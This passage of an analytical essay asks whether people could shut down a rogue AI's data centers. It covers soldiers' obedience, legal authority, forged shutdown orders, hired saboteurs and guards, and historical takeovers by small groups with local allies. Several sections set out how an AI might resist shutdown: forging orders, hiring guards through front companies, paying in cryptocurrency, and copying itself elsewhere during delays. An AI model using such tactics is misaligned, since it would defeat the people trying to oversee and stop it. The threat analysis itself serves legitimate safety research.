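The harm from a shutdown would eventually become visible and affect the soldiers too. Myanmar's banks closed on the first morning of its shutdown. If a shutdown lasted for weeks, soldiers might not be paid, and their families might be unable to buy food with a card or call an ambulance. So a government could probably count on most soldiers to cut a cable on the first day, but it could be less confident that they would guard the cut end for three months.

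Small lapses add up over such a period. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the guards at a site let somebody reconnect it, out of pity, for a bribe or because they no longer see the point. After 86 days, the length of Iran's second shutdown, only 42% of the sites would have stayed disconnected throughout. Iran avoided this problem because its gateway company could enforce the cut from a few control rooms, but a government that had to guard hundreds of separate buildings would face it.

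Outright refusal on the first day would delay closures but usually not prevent them, since the government could send somebody else, as it did in Beijing. If one unit in ten refused each time, and a replacement took six hours to arrive, a plan to close 300 sites would leave about 30 running after the first attempt, three after the second and probably none after the third, 12 hours from the start. If half refused each time, it would take nine attempts, or 48 hours, which is far longer than an AI with a network connection needs to move elsewhere.

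### A survey of American troops

Charli Carpenter's Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops between June 13 and June 30, 2025. The Trump administration had just sent National Guard soldiers and Marines to Los Angeles, so illegal orders were in the news.

Only 9% of the troops said they would obey any order, the researchers reported in The Conversation (2025). Another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. The researchers count the remaining 80% as understanding their duty to disobey illegal orders (UMass Amherst, 2025). When asked for examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey, 26% of the troops spontaneously mentioned harming civilians.

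The troops were more willing to obey when asked about particular orders. Between a third and a half were willing to disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Among troops asked about the nuclear bomb first, 69% said they would drop it, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one survey in a thousand. Reminding the troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

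None of these orders involved cutting off electricity or communications. Still, if more than half of American troops say they might obey an order to destroy a city, it is hard to believe that many would refuse to unplug a data center. But a soldier who learned that the blackout would shut down a hospital might come to see the order as one to harm civilians, which was the most common example troops in the survey gave of an order to disobey.

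People may not act as they say they would in a survey. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Carpenter as calling it "a murkier question" whether the troops would disobey. Soldiers who did not want to confront an officer suggested alternatives such as asking a lot of questions, creating a diversion or "becoming violently ill". In a race against an AI, a few hours of delay from questions could do as much damage as a refusal. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research the survey team cites, found that when some soldiers disobey, even indirectly, others find it easier to do the same.

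### When the order would be lawful

American troops must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and they can face a court-martial for either mistake. But the law favors obedience. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, soldiers are to presume that an order to carry out a military duty is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk unless the order is plainly illegal, such as one to commit a crime. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, quoted in POGO's *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders*, similarly describes a duty to refuse "clearly illegal orders" that violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people. An order to open a cabinet and cut a cable would seldom look clearly illegal to the soldier who received it.

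Whether such an order was legal would depend on where the soldiers were and whom they were fighting. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack only military objectives. Under the usual test, an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A data center that an enemy uses to direct drones would qualify. Even then, commanders may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians and civilian property to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They would have to consider the patients and households that depend on the same building. Lawyers still disagree about whether lost data counts as damage.

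These rules may not apply to a rogue AI. The law of armed conflict covers fighting between states and organized armed groups, and an AI acting for nobody is neither. If the data center were in another country, soldiers could enter it with that country's consent. Without consent, their government would have to argue that it was acting in self-defense.

At home, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids the American armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Congress made an exception in the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against rebellions and some kinds of domestic violence, but it wrote that law with people in mind. National Guard soldiers under a governor's command are not subject to the 1878 act, so they may be the easiest troops to send. A separate difficulty, as the Brown University study showed, is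 whether anyone has the legal power to order the shutdown.

Police have the clearest authority. They can enter a building with a warrant, or without one if they reasonably believe that someone's life is in immediate danger. Courts have long accepted that officials may destroy private property to stop a disaster from spreading. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the town's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to create a firebreak. The owner sued because he had still been carrying out his belongings, and in 1853 the California Supreme Court ruled for Geary. A judge might treat the destruction of a data center the same way if the danger were as obvious as it was in that fire.

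Soldiers at the gate are unlikely to work through all of these legal questions. The deployment to Los Angeles suggests that they follow orders when the law is uncertain. The troops there did so, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the administration had illegally used them for police work. The government appealed.

### Doubts about the threat and the order

Soldiers may agree that they should obey a lawful order to stop a rogue AI but doubt that they are facing one. The early signs of a rogue AI would look like an ordinary fault or the work of a human hacker, and the people at the site would probably say that everything was fine. American soldiers would also remember that in September 2026 their commander-in-chief called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

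An officer can be right to disbelieve an alarm. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right and may have prevented a nuclear war. But an officer who reasoned the same way about a genuine alarm over an AI would give the AI time to escape. Cutting off a data center does far less harm than launching missiles and is much easier to undo, so the officer should need less evidence to do it, though someone would have to explain this in advance.

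The order might be forged. A sealed order or a printed code table would help people check, but many of those in the chain, such as power company crews, have neither. Even unconvincing forgeries could work. If an AI sent every crew nine fake shutdown orders for each real one, a sensible crew with no means of checking would soon ignore them all. Someone already reluctant to obey can also use doubt about an order to delay the shutdown, as General Xu's request for a written order shows, because asking for confirmation is reasonable and hard to punish.

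Forged orders to stand down could be more dangerous than forged orders to attack. Soldiers who have spent a week keeping the power off in their own city will want to believe a message that the danger has passed. A government could require stricter proof for turning a site back on than for turning it off, for example by having an officer deliver the order in person.

Practice would probably make troops more willing to cut off a data center. In the Massachusetts survey, a few questions about unlawful orders changed what many troops said they would do, which suggests that opinions on unfamiliar orders are not very firm. Troops would have fewer reasons to hesitate if they had learned in advance why they might have to cut off a data center, who could legally order it and how to check the order. The same training should cover which orders to refuse, because a government that could black out data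 centers at will could use that power against its opponents, as Myanmar's army did.

### Soldiers who could not refuse

A government worried about hesitant soldiers might prefer to give the job to machines. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse. AI systems that could replace all three, and were loyal to one person, would remove that check, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their effect. The leader would not need to automate a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

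Forethought is discussing AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it published the report, including robots able to do everything a soldier can. It thinks such systems might refuse illegal orders, since their makers would be under pressure to have them follow the law. A machine that refused reliably could be a better check than the troops in the survey. But a president might insist that military AI obey presidential orders, or its designers might never decide what it should do when those orders conflict with the law. An AI company's leaders could also build in secret loyalties that testing would not reveal.

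The shutdowns in Egypt and Iran suggest that possible disobedience is already a weak check on orders to cut off communications. A government needs thousands of soldiers to clear a city's streets by force, and each of them can see what is happening. Iran needed a few network engineers and some company managers to carry out its shutdown, and the one manager known to have hesitated lost his job. Automation would therefore help a ruler more with shooting protesters than with cutting off their communications.

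Automated forces would also undermine the objection. If armies replace soldiers with robots and armed drones, an AI that hacked their control systems would have weapons and would no longer depend on people who might refuse. Forethought describes such hacking as one way a small group could seize power with an AI's help. It adds that an AI that only pretended to serve the plotters might let their coup succeed and then take over from them.

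Forethought's proposed safeguards include buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both would also hinder a rogue AI, which would have to break into several different systems. Armies could take the simpler precaution of leaving the last-resort shutdown to human soldiers with hand tools. Some soldiers might refuse or arrive late, but an AI could not take control of them all through one security flaw.

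## People paid to do violence by an employer they never meet

A rogue AI with money could try to hire armed people to stop soldiers from cutting power to a data center. Timothy Lee doubted that an AI could raise an army even with a trillion dollars, but hiring people for smaller jobs is easier. European officials say that Russia has spent years paying people it finds online to burn buildings and damage railways. Many of these recruits did not know who was paying them. Russia denies the accusations.

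Russia needed people to act for it in countries where it had few of its own, a problem an AI would share. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports an estimate by the risk firm Dragonfly that Russian officers carried out 64% of Moscow's hostile incidents in Europe before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024.

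### A warehouse fire in East London

Late on March 20, 2024, three young men and a driver went to an industrial estate in East London, where two of the men set fire to a warehouse. The businesses there shipped goods to Ukraine, including Starlink equipment. The client was the Wagner Group, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025). Wagner was a Russian mercenary company that Britain had banned as a terrorist organization six months earlier.

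Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in Leicester, approached Wagner online and took instructions from two anonymous profiles. He offered the job to Jake Reeves. Reeves passed it to a friend, Nii Kojo Mensah, who brought in two more men. The judge wrote that "physically no borders were crossed".

| Person and age | Part in the crime | Knew about Wagner before the fire? | Arrest | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
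| Dylan Earl, 20 | Took the job and arranged the fire | Yes | After 21 days | 17 years in custody, 6 on supervised release |
| Jake Reeves, 22 | Recruited Mensah | No | After 29 days | 12 years, then 1 |
| Nii Kojo Mensah, 21 | Recruited the next two and filmed the fire | No | After 30 days | 9 years, then 1 |
| Jakeem Rose, 21 | Lit the fire | No | After 134 days | 8 years and 10 months, then 1 year |
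| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | Found the driver and waited in the car | No | After 134 days | 7 years, then 1 |
| Ashton Evans, 19 | Knew of the plan and did not report it | Yes | After 63 days | 9 years, then 1 |

The sentences of Earl, Reeves and Evans also cover other crimes, such as drug dealing by Earl and Evans. The jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement.

The fire did about £1.3 million of damage and took 60 firefighters to control. It injured nobody, although apartments stood five meters from the warehouse wall. Earl was due £9,000 but received less because he went ahead early without his handler's approval, according to BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*. He told a psychiatrist that he got €5,000 in cryptocurrency, roughly a three-hundredth of the damage. Reeves said he expected £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000,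 which together is about three times what Earl was due. Earl later told Reeves that he would get nothing, and the judge saw no evidence that Mensah received his money.

Cameras on the estate recorded the attack, and Mensah streamed it live to Earl. Earl and Reeves were planning to attack a Russian dissident's restaurant and wine shop in central London and to kidnap him by the time police arrested them. Nobody behind the two anonymous profiles stood trial.

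The case partly supports Lee's view that people hired for a hostile project will reveal it. Earl told online contacts that he worked for a private military company, and Reeves boasted to a friend about the later plans. But the men who burned the warehouse could not have exposed a client they had never heard of. Evans, who bought drugs from Earl, knew part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire. He said nothing to the police, even after reading that they had arrested Earl.

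People who do violence for money can still have scruples. When Earl asked Evans to arrange the attack on the wine shop, Evans named a price of £25,000 but wanted a way to do it without hurting the people who lived above. Someone who will burn a warehouse at night for money may not be willing to shoot at soldiers.

### How often hired saboteurs succeed

Investigators often catch the person who did the job and never reach the one who ordered it. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian recruited online, set fire to a car and two London homes linked to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. Burrows (2026) reports in *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer* that Lavrynovych's Russian-speaking handler, known only as "El Money", promised him payment, threatened him and never paid him for the fires. A jury convicted Lavrynovych in June 2026. A retired police commander who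 had overseen the early investigation said the handler was probably in Russia and used methods very similar to those of Russian intelligence. But the current head of counterterrorism policing said the police had no evidence of state backing.

A rogue AI writing in Russian could have sent the same messages, and the investigation might have ended at the same point. Paid violence could therefore begin long before anybody recognized that an AI was behind it, and the objection's first condition requires that recognition.

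By then the Associated Press had tracked at least 192 Russia-linked attacks across Europe since the 2022 invasion, including cyberattacks and attempted assassinations. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a separate count of physical operations. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents from February 2022 to February 2026 and 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, about 90% acted with at least one other person, and nearly all did it for money. Around half traveled to the target country for the job, and most of that half earned only a few hundred euros.

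ICCT classes Earl among 26 "believers" with pro-Kremlin views. The judge, who had read his messages and the psychiatric reports, thought his professed support for Russia might have been role play and that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". The motive matters here because an AI could offer money more easily than a national cause.

An earlier version of the same count covered 110 acts up to July 2025. The perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, according to the German broadcaster DW. That is a failure rate of 19%, but the true rate is probably higher because intelligence services do not always disclose the plots they stop. The 89 also include acts that did little damage.

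No reliable arrest rate exists. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, some of which may have had nothing to do with Russia. ICCT and GLOBSEC could confidently link only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. A rate based on confirmed incidents would be too high, since many of them become known only when an investigation succeeds.

The people being hired are becoming more dangerous. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarizes a November paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), which compared the 12 months to September 2026 with the year before. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14, and incidents involving explosives from four to 11. Most recruits are still unskilled, although a growing number can carry out more complex attacks. Russia uses its own intelligence officers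 for highly skilled operations against its most important targets, and an AI would have no such officers.

Paid saboteurs have also targeted the kind of network armies depend on. In October 2026, arsonists attacked Starlink sites, including a ground station near Warsaw. The Insider reports that Lithuanian police connected attacks in three EU countries to the same group. Turkey detained 85 members of a gang over the Polish fire, which Poland blamed on Russian intelligence.

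The campaign has so far failed to change government policy. The IISS found that sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defense spending rose by around 12% in both 2024 and 2025. But failed attacks can still be useful to whoever pays for them. In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), the researcher Kinga Redlowska says that they create fear and drain security resources. An AI could benefit from such attacks without changing any policy if it only needed to keep police busy for one night.

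Employing people at a distance also has drawbacks for the employer. *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 of these recruits, found that handlers quite often used the same people again, which gives investigators more connections to trace. It also found that Russian officers' careless security makes Moscow's denials less believable. An AI might be more careful, and police could not arrest it, but they could freeze its accounts and follow its payments.

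### AI agents that hire people

The handler appears to have been human in every European case where one is known. Nobody has shown that an AI commissioned an attack like these, but AI agents began hiring people for ordinary work in 2026.

The marketplace RentAHuman opened on February 1, 2026, to let AI agents pay people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. Workers receive cryptocurrency, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job listings that were public on February 20. Software had posted 99 of them through channels meant for programs, although a person may have been directing it. Two accounts looked more like AI agents acting independently. One belonged to a coding assistant that posted parts of its own work, and the other requested an urgent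 delivery.

The 303 listings drew 50,953 applications, but few of the jobs seem to have been done. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these had no worker recorded. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to find work there and earned nothing.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious listings into six kinds of abuse, such as account fraud, impersonation and social media manipulation. None of the six was violence. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, so the marketplace could have blocked many of them. Workers had little chance of spotting an AI employer, because the site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that had used the software channels.

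By late 2026 RentAHuman was a three-person company. Its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator mentions jobs collecting data for AI and robotics firms and work for an AI-managed laundromat.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It also picked two full-time workers. Legally, they work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). People signed the lease, and the company's staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

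Luna gave one employee warnings and extra training for months without taking formal action, and it recommended dismissal only after someone reminded it of its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A cofounder said that a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

The best-documented refusals by workers concern orders that made no sense. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the staff said they could not cook them and, when Mona suggested a high-speed oven, pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's strangest purchases. People who guarded a building for an AI would also notice foolish orders, and they would have more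 to lose by following them.

These experiments show that an AI can find, choose and direct workers who know that their boss is a machine. The AI did not have to persuade anybody to join a cause, because a real company funded their wages. A rogue AI would instead need a front company, a deceived partner or freelancers who asked few questions.

### A paid army that turned around

Setting fire to an unguarded warehouse is very different from holding off soldiers. The Wagner Group could hold off soldiers, and its mutiny in June 2023 showed how far a paid force can go.

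Wagner's owner, the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, was fighting a Russian defense ministry plan to make his men sign contracts with it. He announced what became a mutiny on June 23, the same day Earl first joined a Wagner channel online. By the next morning, Wagner fighters had occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was running much of the war in Ukraine. Another group drove north toward Moscow and shot down several military aircraft on the way. Prigozhin said they came within 200 kilometers of the capital. Few soldiers or police tried to stop them.

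That evening Prigozhin ordered his men back under a deal arranged by the president of Belarus. The Russian government agreed to drop the charges against him, and he was to leave for Belarus. He later said he had been staging a protest, not trying to seize power, and had turned around to avoid shedding Russian soldiers' blood. He also had little hope of winning. By his own count he had 25,000 men, and no large army unit joined him. Most soldiers seem to have waited to see what others would do, much as Naunihal Singh's research on coups would predict. Two months later Prigozhin died in a plane crash.

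A rich AI could easily have afforded Wagner's wages. President Vladimir Putin said that the Russian state had spent about 86 billion rubles, or roughly $1 billion, on pay and bonuses for Wagner's fighters in the year to May 2023. Lee's trillion dollars would cover that annual spending for about 1,000 years. The American government estimated that Wagner had 50,000 people in Ukraine in early 2023, so the spending was about $20,000 per person.

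But much of what made Wagner dangerous came from the Russian state rather than its payroll. The army supplied tanks, artillery and ammunition. About 40,000 of the fighters in the American estimate were convicts, who had joined for the promise of a pardon as well as for money. Former members said that commanders executed deserters. Pay alone does not explain why Wagner's men kept fighting in the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, where Prigozhin put their deaths at about 20,000.

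Wagner also needed the state's permission to exist. Working as a mercenary is a crime in Russia, but the government chose not to enforce the law against Wagner. After the mutiny, the company handed over more than 2,000 pieces of equipment, including tanks, and the Central Criminal Court found that Russia's leaders took direct control of Wagner. Wagner then took on new roles, including recruiting people in Europe.

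An AI could buy some weapons without a government's help. Rifles are easy to get in the United States, and criminals sell heavier weapons in many countries, but a tank needs a trained crew, spare parts and a hiding place. A private employer can't pardon a convict or make an illegal militia legal, however much money it has. A government that sided with the AI could do both, but its own army would be more useful to the AI than hired fighters.

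Paid fighters may also turn on their employer. The Russian state survived a mutiny by its own mercenaries partly because it had other armed forces. An AI with purely digital power would have only its money and any secrets it could use to blackmail its fighters, unless it hired a second force to watch the first.

Bribing people who already have weapons and uniforms might be cheaper than raising an army. Earl was willing to buy information for Wagner from an online contact who claimed to be a serving British soldier. Selling a document is a much smaller step than firing on comrades, but a soldier who sold the time of a planned raid or a technician who reconnected a cable overnight could help an AI considerably.

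### Holding a building instead of a country

Wagner could not take over Russia, but it held the military headquarters in Rostov for most of a day. An AI trying to delay a shutdown might not need to do more than that.

Planners often assume that an army needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents to control a hostile population. Controlling the 340 million people of the United States would take 6.8 million soldiers, more than five times as many as the country has on active duty. Guarding 300 data centers, with three shifts of ten guards at each, would take 9,000 people. The comparison is rough, since ten guards would not last long against an infantry company, but they could turn away a utility crew or a few police officers.

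The guards could be law-abiding people. More than a million Americans work as security guards, some of them at data centers. A front company could hire a licensed security firm, whose staff would believe they were protecting an ordinary business. They would presumably let in police with a warrant. But a guard who insisted on calling a supervisor first could keep the officers waiting for fifteen minutes without breaking the law or using a weapon, which would give an AI like the one in the earlier examples time to copy itself elsewhere.

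Armed resistance can last much longer if the authorities want to avoid deaths. In February 1993, American federal agents tried to search the home of the Branch Davidians, a religious group near Waco, Texas. Four agents died in a gunfight. The siege that followed lasted 51 days and ended in a fire that killed more than 70 people inside. The Branch Davidians were defending their own home and faith, so hired guards would probably give up sooner.

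During the siege, the FBI cut off the building's electricity. People can hold out for weeks without grid power, but a data center cannot. Guards holding the doors and generators cannot also protect miles of cable and power line outside the fence or escort every fuel truck. Soldiers could therefore shut down a defended site without storming it, although even an hour's warning might let the AI copy itself elsewhere first.

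A larger force would also be harder to keep secret. Suppose that each person who knows the truth has a 1% chance of going to the police each week. Five people would have an 82% chance of keeping the secret for four weeks, but 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of keeping it for even one week. This favors small teams and guards who don't know whom they are protecting. But guards who learn the truth only when soldiers arrive won't have agreed to fight them.

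The AI would also have trouble managing its guards after the siege began. Once soldiers cut the cables, the machines inside could no longer send instructions or pay anybody, and banks could freeze the front company's accounts. A copy of the AI elsewhere might keep paying the guards in cryptocurrency. The AI might also have paid them in advance, but then they could keep the money and go home.

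## Small groups that gained armies of local allies

People who fight beside an outsider for their own reasons have less cause to leave than hired guards, who can keep their pay and go home. Writers who think a rogue AI could win such allies often cite the European conquests of the sixteenth century, in which a few hundred soldiers far from home led tens of thousands of local warriors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, made the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He argued that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

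### Three conquests and a theory

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he held the capital of the Aztec empire, which had ruled several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Europeans, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from opponents with more cannons than he had.

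Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and quarrels within its own ranks. Its technology and diplomacy have to be better than the other side's, but not by much. To show that weapons alone were not enough, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving, and doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans had practice dealing with unfamiliar peoples and so were better at judging whom to befriend and which promises they could break.

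In a talk four months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A newcomer can win a small fight, gain allies and use them in the next one, instead of having to beat everyone at once. If each victory doubled a coalition's size, ten in a row would make it about 1,000 times larger. But a coalition with an 80% chance of winning each fight has only an 11% chance of winning ten in a row. A small force therefore also needs luck, or allies who will take it back after a defeat.

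Luck is hard to rule out, because failed expeditions attract less attention. When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo said that perhaps a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and that attempts on India had probably failed too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated in 1520, later led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Afonso also failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

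### Who took Tenochtitlan

Historians agree that local allies decided the war in Mexico, and many object to the picture of a small force conquering an empire. In *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016), Ross Hassig describes how close Cortés came to losing at the start. He marched inland with about 300 Spaniards and soon ran into the army of Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. Within three weeks he had lost more than 45 men and nearly all his food. If the Tlaxcalans had kept fighting, they would have destroyed him.

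The Tlaxcalans offered Cortés an alliance instead, and Hassig has no doubt that it was their idea. Tlaxcala was slowly losing its war. Armies in central Mexico fought in tight formations with similar weapons, so neither side could easily break the other's line. Spanish crossbows and guns could open a gap, and the much larger Tlaxcalan force could then attack through it.

Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans again in the summer of 1520. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and he lost more than 860 Spaniards and all his cannons. Fewer than 500 men reached Tlaxcala, all of them wounded, and the Tlaxcalans renewed the alliance. When the siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, Cortés had three armies, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies. Kokotajlo gives a higher total of 80,000 to 200,000 allies, and the historian Stefan Rinke puts them in the hundreds of thousands,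 according to Library Journal's *Conquistadors and Aztecs*.

On any of these figures, about 99% of the besiegers were local people. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, therefore rejects the story that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives.

That correction weakens Kokotajlo's claim about what a small force can do by itself, but it supports the part of his argument that matters for AI, because it shows that thousands of armed people chose to keep a dangerous stranger alive.

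### Smallpox

The most common reply to Kokotajlo's post was that the conquerors won because of disease. Smallpox had killed an Inca emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. One critic argued that comparing army sizes is pointless because a society that loses most of its people can no longer coordinate. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the conquerors would still have beaten opponents about 1,000 times their size, instead of 10,000 times.

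The timing of the epidemic in Mexico supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox reached the Aztec heartland in October 1520, about a year after the alliance with Tlaxcala and 11 months after Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage. Hassig estimates that it killed around 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year, and Cortés's allies died of it too. If both local sides lost 40%, the balance between them stayed the same, while each Spaniard, probably immune since childhood, counted for about 1.7 times as much relative to the local forces. But the epidemic also supports the critic's point about coordination. It killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power, and the next ruler could not regain control of the subject cities before the Spaniards returned.

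Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post, limiting the conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. He wrote *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* as he was starting a 1,400-page account by William Prescott, a nineteenth-century Harvard historian. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent scholarship, describes historians who have moved away from Prescott's tradition and from popular explanations based on technology and disease, and who pay more attention to what the local peoples were trying to achieve.

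### What the allies wanted

The Tlaxcalans expected to end up in charge, or at least free of the Aztecs. The archaeologist David Carballo explains their reasoning in *Native conquistadors* (2021). A victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed its neighbors and left their rulers, religion and economy alone. Spain was beginning to build an empire that governed its subjects directly, which the Tlaxcalans had no reason to foresee.

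The Spaniards later broke their treaties, but Tlaxcala did better than most. It kept some self-government for the rest of the century, and its soldiers joined Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Its leaders also sent the king of Spain a history that played down their early battles with Cortés and stressed their loyalty.

The Spaniards gained control slowly. Hassig writes that pacifying Mexico took many years after the capital fell. In Peru, Pizarro's puppet emperor rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Spain did not finish the conquest until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. People who replied to Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards at first left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through them. An AI that took over with human help might likewise have to govern for decades through helpers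 who would still be armed.

### A company with an army

The directors of the English East India Company were closer to a rogue AI's position than Cortés, who was on the battlefield with his allies. From London, they paid and instructed soldiers they never met, even though a letter to Calcutta took about half a year by sail.

The company began in 1600 as a trading business and at first employed a handful of guards. It grew by taking sides in disputes among Indian rulers, as Dwarkesh Patel observes in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview about how an AI takeover might happen. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 company troops defeated nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The next year the company got the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province. Taxes and trade then paid for its armies, according to World History Encyclopedia's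 *The Armies of the East India Company*, and the armies conquered more land to tax.

Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, were much cheaper to recruit than Europeans and less likely to fall ill, as Herring notes in the journal *Essays in History*. The company offered them good pay, pensions, land grants and a respected position. An 1856 gazetteer reproduced by The Victorian Web gives the size of the whole force in 1845.

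| Force | Europeans | Local soldiers | European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 600 | 60,000–75,000 | About 1% |
| East India Company, 1845 | 13,715 | 235,684 | 5.5% |
| The same, with British Army regiments in India | 41,827 | 235,684 | 15% |
| Company's Bengal Army, 1857 | 24,000 | 135,000 | 15% |

A rogue AI with purely digital power would have 0% in the last column. This difference is larger than it looks because Europeans held almost all the command posts in the Indian regiments, and the encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* calls the all-European units the core of the company's strength. The directors could rely on officers who shared their language, had families in Britain and would be in danger themselves if the sepoys rebelled. An AI would have to trust local commanders, but it could message all of them in seconds, while the directors waited about a year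 for an answer to a letter.

Even commanders from the home country put their own interests first. Robert Clive and Warren Hastings, both governors of Bengal, were accused of using their positions to get rich, and Cortés began his campaign against his governor's orders. An AI's human commanders would face the same temptations, with no government at home that could put them on trial.

### The year the sepoys turned

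In May 1857 soldiers of the Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut and took Delhi the next day. The National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* lists poor pay and pensions, few promotions and contempt from British officers among the causes. The final provocation was a rumor that the army had greased its new rifle cartridges with pig and cow fat, which would offend Muslims and Hindus. The unrest eventually affected all ten of the army's light cavalry regiments and most of its 74 Indian infantry regiments. Some British officers refused to believe that their own men would rebel until it was too late.

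There were only 35,000 British soldiers in India, and reinforcements took months to arrive. The company's side survived that long largely because other Indians fought for it or stayed out. Its armies in Madras and Bombay mostly did not rebel. Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas supported the British, partly because they feared a return of the Mughal emperors, who had once ruled much of India. The rebels disagreed about what should replace the company, and many mutineers went home.

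The East India Company controlled an army of foreigners from a distance for about a century, then lost most of its largest force in a few months and still won the war. The British government, whose troops had helped rescue the company, then took over both India and the army, and the company did not survive. An AI rescued by an armed ally might likewise lose its servers to that ally.

### What an AI would bring instead of cannons

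The conquests strongly support one assumption behind the AI argument, that armed people often side with a dangerous outsider against a nearby enemy, even after fighting the outsider themselves. The Tlaxcalans and the Sikhs both did so.

The comparison is much weaker on what the outsider brings. A commenter on Timothy Lee's article in Understanding AI points out that Europeans arrived with cannons and muskets, and would otherwise have needed decades to make guns from scratch. This fits Hassig's account, in which the Tlaxcalans wanted the Spaniards for their weapons. In his thought experiment, Kokotajlo asks what the weapons could have done without the Spaniards, but a rogue AI would be like clever Spaniards who had landed with nothing, and none of his three cases tests that.

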